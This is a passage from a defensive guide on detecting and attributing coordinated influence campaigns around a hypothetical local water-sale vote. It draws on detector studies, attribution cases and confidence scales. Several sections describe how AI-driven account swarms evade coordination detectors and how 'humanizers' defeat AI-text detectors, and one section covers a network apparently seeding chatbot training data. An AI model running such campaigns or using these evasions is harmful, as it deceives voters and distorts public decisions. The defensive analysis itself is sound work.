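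*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers can detect coordination well but have had only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic. Automation scores are not enough to make this distinction. In two of the three case studies where Pacheco and colleagues could check, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans. An attribution body therefore needs separate evidence of deception, such as stolen profile pictures or invented addresses, before it calls a cluster of accounts fake.

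### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector can be wrong in most of its flags if fake accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1% are fake. The detector catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones:

| | Wrongly flags 2% of real users | Wrongly flags 0.1% of real users |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts flagged (90% of 10,000) | 9,000 | 9,000 |
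| Real accounts flagged (out of 990,000) | 19,800 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 90% |

The base rate, the share of accounts that are fake, matters as much as the detector. In the crowd that backed the water sale, 1,100 of 4,000 accounts were fake. The first detector would flag 990 of those and 58 real accounts, so about 94% of its flags would be right. But investigators don't know the base rate when they start, and they can't use a figure from another case.

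An attribution body should therefore never name an individual account as fake just because a detector flagged it, though a flag is a reason to look more closely. Even with the better detector in the table, one in ten flagged accounts would belong to a real person. The body can publish an estimate for a whole crowd based on a sample of accounts it has checked, and list individual accounts only when other evidence supports each one.

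The Hamilton 68 dashboard shows what can go wrong with a list that outsiders can't check. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, launched it in 2017 to track about 600 Twitter accounts that it linked to Russian influence efforts. It kept the list secret, and many news reports described the accounts as Russian bots. In January 2023, the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal emails showing that Twitter staff had reconstructed the list and thought the accounts were neither clearly Russian nor clearly bots. The Alliance replied that it had never claimed they were all bots or under Russian control, and that journalists had misread the dashboard. Publishing the selection rules and an error rate would have made that misreading much harder.

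Bot detectors have also been unreliable. In 2020 Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested Botometer, then a widely used tool for scoring Twitter accounts, on 4,134 accounts they already knew to be bots or humans. Its scores varied enough over three months that it misclassified both bots and humans, and it was less reliable in German than in English. Those results are old, but newer bots have made the task harder. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that accounts driven by language models adapt their language and behaviour, which noticeably reduces the performance of even leading detectors.

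### Detecting AI-written text

AI detectors have become very good at judging long English texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave AI models a single document and asked who had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the paper's authors. Of 9,687 English documents written by humans, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. At Gemini's rate, a search of the million accounts above would wrongly flag about 100 people instead of 19,800.

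But the documents in that study averaged 751 words, and a supposed resident in the water vote might write twenty. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, show how a threshold that works on long text can fail on short text. Scores for short passages vary more, so more human passages cross the line by chance. If the average score for human text stays the same, the rate of wrong flags at length n is:

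1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

Here n₀ is the passage length at which the analysts set the threshold, z is the threshold in standard deviations above the average, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human passages has a z of 2.33. At a quarter of the length, the square root is one half, so the threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average and wrongly flags 12% of human passages.

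The researchers then tested three detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They set a threshold at which Binoculars, the best of the three, wrongly flagged about 5% of human passages at 200 tokens. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 29% of human passages at 10 tokens. Setting a separate threshold for each length lowered the average rate of false flags to 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 11% of AI-written passages at 10 tokens and 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan therefore want detectors to return "insufficient evidence" when a text is too short. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) similarly excludes texts of under 70 tokens. Newer detectors may need fewer words, but a reply as short as "Sell it" contains little evidence for any detector to use.

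In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on posts of realistic length. They had two language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, producing 263,594 pairs of real and generated messages that averaged about 150 characters. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI-written post a higher score than a random human one, so guessing would give 0.5. Existing detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70, and the best new detector, trained on the researchers' own data, scored 0.97. But on posts from AI-driven bots that had operated on Twitter, the new detectors scored only about 0.72. An attribution body should expect a similar drop when it moves from test data to a live case. It can recover some accuracy by averaging the scores of all an account's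 posts, as the researchers do.

Even a correct finding that AI wrote a post doesn't show that AI runs the account. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on academic abstracts that a language model had lightly edited. One detector, Pangram, flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. When the researchers put AI-written versions through "humanizers", programs that disguise machine text, detectors caught fewer than 4%. A resident who asks a chatbot to fix her spelling could therefore face more suspicion than an operator who runs AI-written posts through a humanizer.

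Text analysis can also suggest which developer to ask for records, but the result is only a lead. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the developer correctly for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For eight other developers, accuracy was at most 35%, and the models tested usually attributed text from the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude.

The same ability threatens the anonymity of genuine residents. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the usernames of very active Reddit users 69% of the time from the text of a single comment. An attribution body should forbid its analysts from identifying ordinary people this way.

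### AI agents that avoid looking alike

Network tests depend on similarities in what accounts post and when, and a language model can remove many of them with little effort. An operator can ask the model for a thousand differently worded posts, publish them over several hours and leave out a shared link. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to go further and train AI swarms to copy the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots movements.

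Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured how much such disguises help. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Iran and Israel. Into copies of the real data they inserted fictional campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels, without posting anything online. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed the campaign's story. Because the researchers knew which channels were fake, they could score five kinds of detector exactly:

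| What the detector compares | Campaign it finds (AUC) | Change that weakens it (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts (perfect) | Each channel rewords the post (0.36–0.53) |
| Shared links | Posts with the same link (perfect) | No link (no better than chance) |
| Posting times | All channels post within five minutes (0.95–0.97) | Posts spread over six hours (0.42–0.54) |
| Similar wording | Reworded stories about named organisations (0.86–0.93) | Vague stories without names (0.74–0.80) |
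| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day (1.00) | One vague post a day (0.87–0.94) |

Comparing the meaning of posts works well against loud campaigns, even when half the channels write in Russian and half in English. For quiet campaigns, on average at most one of the ten channels that the detector ranked as most suspicious was fake. The detector's scores for these campaigns still look respectable because they don't reflect how rare fake channels are.

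When the researchers lowered the threshold enough to catch 80% of a quiet campaign, the detector also flagged 17% of genuine channels. With ten fake channels among 195 genuine ones, that means about 32 false flags and eight correct ones. The detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels close to Iran, 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. A detector that compares wording had a different bias, and in one period it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. These differences probably arise because channels in some communities relay the same news sources and so resemble one another. A body that applied one threshold to everyone could therefore still wrongly flag some political camps much more often than others.

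AI agents don't always vary their behaviour so carefully. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) ran 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones on a simulated platform for 50 rounds, repeating each setup three times. The campaign agents had to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. They knew only their goal in the first setup, also knew who their teammates were in the second, and met regularly to vote on strategy in the third.

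Their posts were far more alike than those of ordinary agents, with similarity scores of 0.89 to 0.91 compared with 0.61 to 0.63. The overlap in what they reshared rose from 0.28 to 0.31 to 0.35 across the three setups, compared with 0.11 for ordinary agents. Nobody had told the agents how to coordinate, so a swarm may not be hard to detect just because it lacks central instructions. But their task rewarded visibility, and an operator who also told the agents to avoid one another and vary their arguments might get quite different figures.

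### Whether simulations predict real performance

Simulations are attractive because the experimenter knows which accounts are fake. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested how closely a simulation matches real activity by building an artificial version of their Telegram network, with a language model simulating 100 of the real channels. The simulation tracked the daily volume of messages about the conflict fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86. But when the Iran–Israel war began, simulated activity on the subject only doubled, while real activity rose more than tenfold.

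The researchers then placed campaigns inside the simulation. A detector that had found the same kind of campaign perfectly in real data now scored about 0.6, little better than chance. The score fell partly because the campaign channels published more cover posts than before, but mainly because the simulated ordinary channels were too alike. By the detector's measure, they resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones did, so the campaign channels didn't stand out. Some ordinary agents also repeated the campaign's story after seeing it, and the detector then flagged several of them as part of the campaign.

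Schroeder and his co-authors have not yet put a detector through such a test in IO Factory, their campaign simulator. Their main experiments compared 13 pairs of runs. Each run had 10,000 simulated citizens, and one run in each pair also had 1,000 campaign agents. The campaigns moved the average belief by between 0.13 and 0.34 points on a ten-point scale, but a language model rated each post's persuasiveness and a fixed formula converted the rating into a change of belief. The experiments show that the software can run a large campaign and trace every step, but not whether a detector that succeeds there would succeed on X or Facebook.

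Tests on real data can also be misleading. Iannucci and colleagues found that their simplest models of chance worked best on the 26 known operations, probably because those accounts had made little effort to blend in with ordinary posting patterns. That may also be why platforms caught them. A detector that does very well on past takedowns could therefore miss a more careful operator.

The most useful tests add artificial campaigns to saved posts from real users, as the first TeleTwin experiment did. The background is then realistic, and testers know which posts belong to the artificial campaigns. Fully simulated platforms are better for finding ways a detector might fail than for estimating how often it will.

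### A test protocol

For the water vote, an attribution body could proceed like this:

1. **Fix the rules.** Before looking at the suspicious accounts, the analysts write down the traces, time windows, minimum activity, model of chance and thresholds. They send the document to another node, so that nobody can adjust a threshold later to include or clear someone.

2. **Build a comparison group.** They collect accounts of genuine people who campaign together, such as tenants' groups, unions and residents who used a template to object to last year's budget. The group should include different political camps and people who write in a second language. Ordinary users aren't enough, because activists are the people whom a coordination test is most likely to accuse.

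3. **Measure the errors.** The analysts run the test on the comparison group and report the results for each community separately. If the test flags none of 300 genuine accounts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would take about 3,000 accounts without a single wrong flag.

4. **Plant campaigns.** They add AI-written campaigns to an offline copy of the data, including quiet ones with reworded posts, and count how many the test misses.

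5. **Run the test on both sides.** Accounts that oppose the sale go through the same procedure as those that support it. Texts that are too short get "insufficient evidence", not a low score.

6. **Use a second method.** It should rely on different evidence. If the first test compares the meaning of posts, the second could examine when the accounts appeared and whether their profile pictures came from other people. Platform records would be stronger still, where the body can get them.

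7. **Review by hand.** Two analysts separately examine each cluster and look for innocent explanations, such as a share button or a campaign app. Accounts from the comparison group are mixed in, and the analysts don't know which they are.

The second method only helps if it makes different mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two AI-text detectors on 1.77 million English web pages, all published before capable language models existed. Both detectors wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. In the million-account example, a second detector with the same 90% and 2% rates and independent errors would cut the wrong flags from 19,800 to 396, while keeping 8,100 of the 9,000 right ones. About 95% of the accounts flagged by both detectors would then be fake. But the same study found that the two detectors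 tended to catch the same AI-written texts, so a careful operator might evade both.

The hidden comparison accounts in step 7 also test the reviewers. If the reviewers call 6 of 100 genuine activists fake, the body should publish that error rate beside its finding, and it shouldn't list any account on their judgement alone.

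## Naming who is responsible and stating how sure the body is

Suppose the tests show that 1,100 of the accounts backing the water sale acted together under invented identities. Residents will want to know who was behind them, but the body can't determine that from statistics about posts. It needs to make several separate findings, and the evidence for one rarely proves the next.

### The ladder of findings

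| Finding | Evidence it needs | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The accounts were coordinated | Similarity that neither chance nor genuine campaigning explains | All the accounts take the same side |
| 2. One operator ran them | Signs of shared control, such as the same devices, email domain or AI customer account | Similar wording |
| 3. A named contractor was the operator | Records that tie a firm to that control, such as domain registrations, work files or staff testimony | The firm advertises this kind of work |
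| 4. A named sponsor paid | A contract, or an invoice that matches a bank payment | The sponsor benefited |
| 5. A state directed the work | Instructions from officials, or their control of the operation | State media repeated the messages |

Investigators don't have to take these steps in order, since a former employee's invoice might reveal the sponsor first. But each finding needs its own confidence level, because uncertainty accumulates with each step. Suppose the body is 95% sure that one operator ran the accounts. If so, it is 80% sure that the operator was a particular consultancy, and if both findings are right, it is 60% sure that the bidder paid. The chance that all three findings are true is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 46%. A report that the bidder had hired the consultancy to run the accounts would therefore more likely be wrong than right, despite the strong evidence that one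 operator ran them.

Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, divide the top rung further, using a scale that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. At the weak end, a government ignores an operation or encourages it, for example when officials repeat its claims. A government that "shapes" an operation has informal contacts with the people running it. If it "coordinates" the operation, it shares information or gives technical help, perhaps under a procurement contract. At the strong end, a government orders the work or has its own staff do it. Proving either takes evidence of command, which investigators seldom find in public material.

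International law's test is towards the strong end of that scale. Under Brazil's 2021 position, reproduced by the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia, a state is responsible for private groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Encouragement doesn't meet that test. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, object to undefined labels such as "Kremlin-backed" because they leave the relationship unclear. An attribution body should describe the relationship, for example "a ministry paid the contractor".

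### Technical, behavioural and contextual evidence

Pamment and Smith sort the evidence into three types. Technical evidence consists of traces such as server addresses, domain registrations and payments. Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, for example which accounts post first and which amplify them. Contextual evidence covers the content, the timing and who stands to gain. Pamment and Smith add a legal and ethical assessment, which helps decide whether to accuse someone publicly but not whether the accusation is true. They also note whether each item comes from open, proprietary or classified sources. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024) draws on their work and counts account creation dates and email addresses among the technical evidence that platforms hold.

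Researchers outside the platforms rarely make an attribution from start to finish. Of the 59 research reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 19 made an attribution, 26 cited somebody else's and 10 added evidence to one. They call most attributions "inherited", meaning that a platform identifies the culprit from data it does not share and alerts a few trusted researchers, who then look for public examples. Three nodes that inherited the same conclusion would share one vote.

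Smith and colleagues rate financial records among the strongest evidence and the hardest to get. Technical clues vary widely in value. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched for websites that replaced them. It counted only sites that shared at least two technical features with known RT sites, such as a server address and an analytics account.

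Smith and colleagues are less strict in their own example, a website tied to the network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded Russia's Internet Research Agency. One clue is that the site used free security certificates from Let's Encrypt and renewed them about every 90 days. Millions of other websites use the same certificates, which expired after 90 days, so this clue hardly distinguishes a Russian operation from an ordinary site. The researchers admit that none of their indicators proves anything alone and rely on the combination, but several clues this weak are not strong evidence even together.

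Contextual evidence is a poor basis for naming a sponsor, because many people may genuinely share the sponsor's views. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, allows for this in its FIMI Exposure Matrix, introduced in March 2025 to classify the channels used in foreign manipulation campaigns. The matrix has four levels: official state channels, state-controlled outlets, state-linked channels that hide the link, and state-aligned channels with no proven link. According to EUvsDisinfo, investigators can attribute the first three to a state, but not necessarily the fourth.

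The matrix concerns foreign states, but it can be adapted to the water vote. The bidder might have an official page, a newsletter it openly owns and a residents' group it secretly funds. A second residents' group might simply agree with the bidder, and its members would be justifiably angry if a report put them in the same category as the secretly funded one.

Even specialists leave most cases unattributed. In its fourth threat report, from March 2026, the EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents it documented to Russia and 6% to China, and named no state for almost two-thirds.

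### Confidence levels and standards of proof

Readers disagree about what "likely" means, so a body has to set a percentage range for each term it uses. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means 25–35% and "highly likely" means 80–90%. Even specialists can use their own terms inconsistently. Smith and colleagues print a table in which "high" confidence means 60–79% and "very high" means 80% or more, but in their main case study they use "high" for 80% and above.

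Courts apply standards of proof without official percentages. In an ordinary civil case in Britain or the United States, a claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some graver civil matters, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A percentage is no substitute for a trial, where the accused can challenge witnesses, so the legal equivalents in this suggested scale are only rough:

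| Grade | Probability | Rough legal equivalent | Findings allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved | Below 55% | None | None |
| Probable | 55–79% | More likely true than not | Coordination, marked as provisional |
| Very probable | 80–94% | Clear and convincing | Coordination or a common operator, without a name |
| Nearly certain | 95% or more | Closest to beyond reasonable doubt | A named contractor, sponsor or state |

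Naming someone requires the top grade of confidence because a mistake harms a particular person or firm. If the body named suspects whenever it was 80% sure, one in five accusations would be false, and at 95% one in twenty still would be. The body should also require two independent kinds of evidence before it names anyone, at least one of them from outside the accounts.

People also have to trust whoever produced the percentage. Davis and colleagues list what makes an attribution credible: strong evidence, the right skills, a record of accuracy, a reputation for objectivity, and a transparent method with independent review. A new body has no record or reputation, so it has to rely on evidence that others can check. Eichensehr argues that international law should require states that publicly accuse one another to publish such evidence. In 2020 she wrote that the United States, France, the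 Netherlands and the United Kingdom were blocking standards of this kind.

### How two clues combine

Suppose the body has established that one of five consultancies ran the water campaign, with no reason yet to suspect any of them more than the others. Consultancy A then starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Investigators discover that the fake profile pictures came from a server that A rents. Other firms use the server too, but the investigators judge this discovery eight times likelier if A is guilty than if it is innocent. They multiply the odds by eight:

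1/4 × 8 = 2, so the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%

Next, a former employee hands over an invoice from A for "community engagement", dated the week the accounts appeared. The investigators judge this five times likelier if A is guilty:

2 × 5 = 10, so the odds are 10 to 1, or 91%

The second step works only if the clues are independent, meaning that one makes the other likelier only by making A's guilt likelier. If the employee had read about the server in a newspaper and forged the invoice to match, the invoice would add nothing, and the probability would stay at 67%. If the clues partly overlapped, so that the invoice multiplied the odds by only 1.5, the probability would be 75%.

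The result also depends on how many firms could be responsible. With twenty possible firms instead of five, A would start at 5%, and the same two clues would raise that to only 68%. The factors of eight and five are judgements, so nodes should estimate them separately and publish the range of results. Even at 91%, the body would not name A under the scale above.

Smith and colleagues' main case study shows how one clue can be counted twice. They examined 86 clusters of messages about Ukrainian corruption from July to December 2023. Analysts had classed the clusters as pro-Kremlin partly because of their narratives. The researchers then treated the match between those narratives and Russian state messaging as evidence of Russia's involvement, but a feature used to select the messages can't also count as new evidence of who sent them. They concluded, with at least 80% confidence, that the campaign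 was "state-shaped to state-coordinated", although they had no payment records or contracts. They did have other evidence, including instructions from a group called the Digital Army of Russia, so the conclusion may be right.

### What three accusers showed

In the bot farm case of July 2024, the US Justice Department seized two web domains, searched 968 X accounts and published the sworn affidavits behind both actions. Defense One (2024) reported that the accounts were linked to the two domains, and the Justice Department tied the accounts together through the domains' email servers. That is good evidence of a common operator, because whoever controls an email domain can create as many addresses as they need to register accounts.

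The affidavits also trace the project to a deputy editor-in-chief at RT in 2022. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* adds that RT executives approved it and that Russia's security service, the FSB, was involved. American, Dutch and Canadian agencies described the software, Meliorator, in a joint advisory that CyberScoop covered. But the FBI identified the accounts after input from an unnamed "U.S. government" source, and outsiders can't verify what happened inside RT. American judges issue search warrants on "probable cause", a much lower standard than a conviction requires.

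VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, published more of its evidence and reasoning in a May 2025 report on 77 operations by a Russian campaign that Microsoft named Storm-1516. In the report, released through its parent body, SGDSN, VIGINUM uses weaker wording where it has weaker evidence. It calls the involvement of John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, proven. It links 293 websites to his network based on how their owner registered and configured them, and it lists the sites so that others can check.

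VIGINUM describes the campaign only as "potentially coordinated" by Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The Washington Post had obtained documents from a European intelligence service that accused a GRU officer of funding and coordinating the campaign. VIGINUM found a man with a name similar to the officer's on the programme of a 2022 Moscow conference that Dougan also attended. It also found leaked data that listed the GRU's headquarters as the officer's address. But it wrote that it could not confirm that the officer or his unit was directly involved.

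The French Foreign Ministry made a stronger claim on the same day. In *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries implicated in the Storm-1516 manoeuvres* (2025), it described an "attack group created by Russia". The ministry may have had secret evidence, but readers of both documents can't tell whether it knew more than VIGINUM or was less cautious. The campaign continued after it was exposed. Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026), in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*, counted 30 false claims aimed at France and Germany.

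The GoLaxy documents describe a Chinese company's profiling tools and AI personas. The company denied having developed a bot network. If the documents are genuine, they are good evidence of what the company could do or planned to do, but investigators would still have to match particular accounts to its system before blaming the company for a campaign.

| Case | Highest finding | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
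|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | State direction | The domains, suspended accounts and sworn statements | How the FBI found the accounts, and what RT approved |
| VIGINUM | Dougan's role proven; GRU coordination only potential | Website lists, registration data and archived posts | The intelligence documents about the GRU |
| GoLaxy documents | A company's tools and plans | The released documents | Whether the company used the tools in a given campaign |

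### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election shows the danger of acting on an attribution before outsiders can check it. On 24 November, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put far behind, won the first round with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned heavily on TikTok and declared no spending. The Constitutional Court validated the result on 2 December. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis released declassified files from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. On 6 December the court annulled the election, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round.

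According to the files, about 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting Georgescu became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Almost 800 of them dated from 2016 and had done little until then. One TikTok user had paid other users about $381,000 to promote him. The files also mentioned more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. They suggested that a state was responsible and described Russia's record of interference, but they contained no contract, order or payment that tied Russia to the TikTok campaign. They also didn't include a list of the 25,000 accounts for outside researchers to test.

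Later that month the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the money behind one part of the campaign to the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate. An agency working for the party had commissioned videos in which about 130 influencers described an ideal president without naming anyone, and Georgescu's name then filled the comments. The party denied meaning to help him. The declassified files had compared this influencer campaign to a Russian one in Ukraine.

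The party's payments don't rule out Russian involvement, because they explain only one set of videos and not the older accounts or the $381,000. In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general blamed a Russian hybrid campaign. But the resemblance to Russian methods had suggested the wrong sponsor for the videos the party paid for, and the public learned this only after the court had annulled the vote.

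In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, concluded that a court should not annul an election solely on classified intelligence, because outsiders can't verify it. The Romanian judges faced a dilemma, with the second round two days away. But an attribution body working from the public evidence could have reported only that some accounts looked coordinated, that influencers had hidden who paid them, and that nobody had yet established who the sponsor was. When a government offers such a body secret files, it should use them as leads and publish only findings that hold up without them.

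### The Pravda network and the problem of intent

Investigators can identify a network and still disagree about its purpose. In February 2024, VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network under the name Portal Kombat. Its websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in many languages. VIGINUM later found that the network had relayed claims from at least 15 Storm-1516 operations, probably opportunistically.

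Few people seem to read the sites. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, suggested that the operators were writing for AI systems instead, hoping that the articles would enter training data and change chatbots' answers. Dougan had publicly argued that Russian narratives could influence AI worldwide. His remark makes this explanation more plausible, but it isn't direct evidence of what the operators of a different network wanted.

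Tests of chatbots gave very different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of answers and references to the network in 8%. They thought the chatbots mainly cited the network when better sources were scarce. The two teams asked different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that chatbots had improved.

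Neither test could establish what the operators intended, because chatbots may pick up articles that someone published to please a funder or attract search traffic, and a deliberate attempt to influence AI may fail. Since the body's mandate excludes motive, it could report who ran the sites, what they copied and how often chatbots cited them, without making a finding about their purpose.

### False flags

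Attackers sometimes plant evidence against someone else. In April 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. Many people blamed a "Cyber Caliphate", whose apparent motives fitted the attack. Davis and colleagues recount that by June the security company FireEye had traced it to a Russian group through its infrastructure, software and timestamps. Attackers can fake these clues too. A hacking group known as Cloud Atlas used a document from a Spanish speaker's computer, Arabic text and Hindi characters, probably to confuse investigators. Davis and colleagues warn that if investigators treated one type of clue as decisive, skilled attackers would concentrate on faking it.

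Asking who benefits doesn't solve the problem, because an operator can make a campaign look like the work of the obvious beneficiary. In the water vote, an opponent of the sale could run clumsy fake accounts supporting it and then expose them.

The calculation can include this risk. Suppose investigators would obtain an invoice like A's 40% of the time if A were guilty and 8% of the time if A were innocent, which gives the earlier factor of five. If a rival might plant one in another 12% of cases where A is innocent, the factor falls to 40/20, or two, and the final probability drops from 91% to 80%. A payment record obtained directly from a bank would lose much less of its value, because a rival would struggle to plant it. Before the body names anyone, one node should make the strongest case it can against a different suspect, and the others should say which evidence rules that suspect out.

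### When to name no one

Sometimes the body should withhold a name even when it is nearly certain who is responsible. Smith and colleagues suggest that analysts might leave out an EU resident who spreads pro-Kremlin messages, because of free-speech protections, but that a direct link to a Russian company could justify disclosure. The same reasoning would protect a student who ran thirty of the water accounts for an hourly wage. The report could name the consultancy that hired her and refer to her by a code. The body should also withhold a name if publishing the only convincing evidence would expose a whistleblower.

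More often the evidence will not reach the top of the ladder, and the report should go no further than the evidence does. A draft might read: "It is nearly certain that one operator ran these 1,100 accounts. It is probable that the operator was a commercial contractor, but this finding is too weak to publish as an attribution. We have not determined who paid." Under the scale above, the second sentence should be cut, because readers would remember the contractor and forget the qualification.

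Pamment and Smith point out that research into an operation's methods is valuable even when nobody can say who coordinated it. The council could disregard the 1,100 accounts when judging support for the sale, no matter who had paid for them.

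## Publishing findings, correcting them and measuring accuracy

The council can disregard the 1,100 accounts only if it hears about them before the vote and councillors on both sides believe the report. Readers therefore need enough material to test the finding, including the reasons it might be wrong.

### A template for the report

OpenAI divided its August report on the International Burke Institute into four parts: the actor, the AI activity, the non-AI activity and the impact. That layout separates the posts that users wrote with ChatGPT from the articles on the institute's website, and an attribution body should do the same. It also has to tell readers which other explanations it considered and whether any node disagreed. For the water vote, with invented details, the core of the report could look like this:

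| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did one operator run accounts that supported the sale? |
| Data and gaps | Public posts from both camps and answers from two AI developers. One platform supplied no login records, and a third developer declined to search. |
| Method | Tests of meaning, posting times and profile pictures, with thresholds fixed in advance. Code and error rates attached. |
| Finding | One operator ran the 1,100 listed accounts. Investigators found nothing against the other 2,900 and have not determined who the operator was. |
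| Confidence | Nearly certain (95% or more) |
| Rival explanations | Real residents sharing a campaign app: rejected, because most of the profile pictures belong to strangers in other countries. Many residents using one writing aid: rejected, because two customers generated 880 of the posts. |
| Dissent | Four nodes agree. Node E thinks two operators may have divided the accounts between them. |
| Funding | Each node's funders, and any ties to the water company, the bidder or the platforms |
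| What would change the conclusion | Proof that more than 50 of the accounts belong to real residents, or login records that point to unrelated users |

Critics can learn from the last entry what to look for. By writing it, the body also commits, before anyone knows the answer, to what would count as a mistake.

### From draft to release

1. **Internal challenge (5 working days).** A node that did not work on the case tries to prove the finding wrong, and the investigators answer in writing.
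2. **Outside review (10 working days).** Two reviewers who receive no money from the network rerun the code and check a sample of the evidence. The body publishes their comments with the report.
3. **Removal of private data (during the review).** Editors cut any remaining names, addresses and faces of residents from the text and screenshots. They also paste each quoted post into a search engine, because an exact quotation can lead straight to its author.
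4. **Notice and reply (10 working days).** Anyone the body intends to name receives the finding and the evidence behind it, except material that would expose a source. The body prints the reply beside the finding and states what it changed as a result.
5. **Final vote.** The nodes vote again on the revised text, and everyone receives it at the same moment.

When the operator is unknown, the body should write to the listed accounts and offer a private way to prove that a real person runs the account. Residents whom the tests wrongly flagged have the most to lose and are the best source of corrections.

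*Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) showed that reporters can follow much of this practice under time pressure. The reporters published in late May, shortly before Armenia's June election, and described a leaked plan to influence that vote through a news site. Before publishing, they asked the Russian presidential administration and the Social Design Agency, a Moscow-backed PR firm, for comment. They warned that many of the files had no clear author. The files mentioned a retired American general's media appearances. The reporters wrote that the documents did not state whether he knew whom he was dealing with, and they printed his answer.

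### The last days before a vote

The full procedure takes five weeks, but the water campaign lasted ten days, so the obvious solution is to publish in stages. Eichensehr recounts that after the Democratic National Committee hack, voters had the accusations by CrowdStrike and the US government before the 2016 election, but a grand jury did not indict Russian intelligence officers until July 2018.

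An attribution body could issue a short first notice that covers only coordination, names nobody and is marked "provisional". A second node would still have to challenge the notice, one outside reviewer would have to review it, and the listed accounts would have a day to answer. The body would name a contractor or sponsor only after the full procedure, even if that means waiting until after the vote.

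Evidence that arrives two days before polling is the hard case. A false finding published then could make one side lose the vote, and no correction would reach people in time. But if the body never published findings so close to a vote, operators would know when to launch. A sensible compromise is to raise the threshold in the last three days, so that the body publishes coordination findings only if they are at least very probable, and to apply that rule to every camp. The body should adopt the rule long before any particular election.

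### Judging reach with the breakout scale

Reports also need some way to say how far a campaign spread. In 2020 the researcher Ben Nimmo proposed one that investigators can apply while an operation is still running, because it relies on observable data. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sets out six categories:

| Category | How far the operation spread | What it might look like in the water vote |
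|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Posts stay in one residents' group |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The same residents also see them on a local forum |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Students and football fans pass them on |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it | A newspaper quotes the accounts as public opinion |
| 5 | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for mayor repeats their slogan |
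| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The council approves the sale because of the posts |

OpenAI put the Burke Institute campaign at the lower end of Category Three. Most of the campaign's posts had few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated another 2026 case Category One because it found activity on one platform and no sign of breakout.

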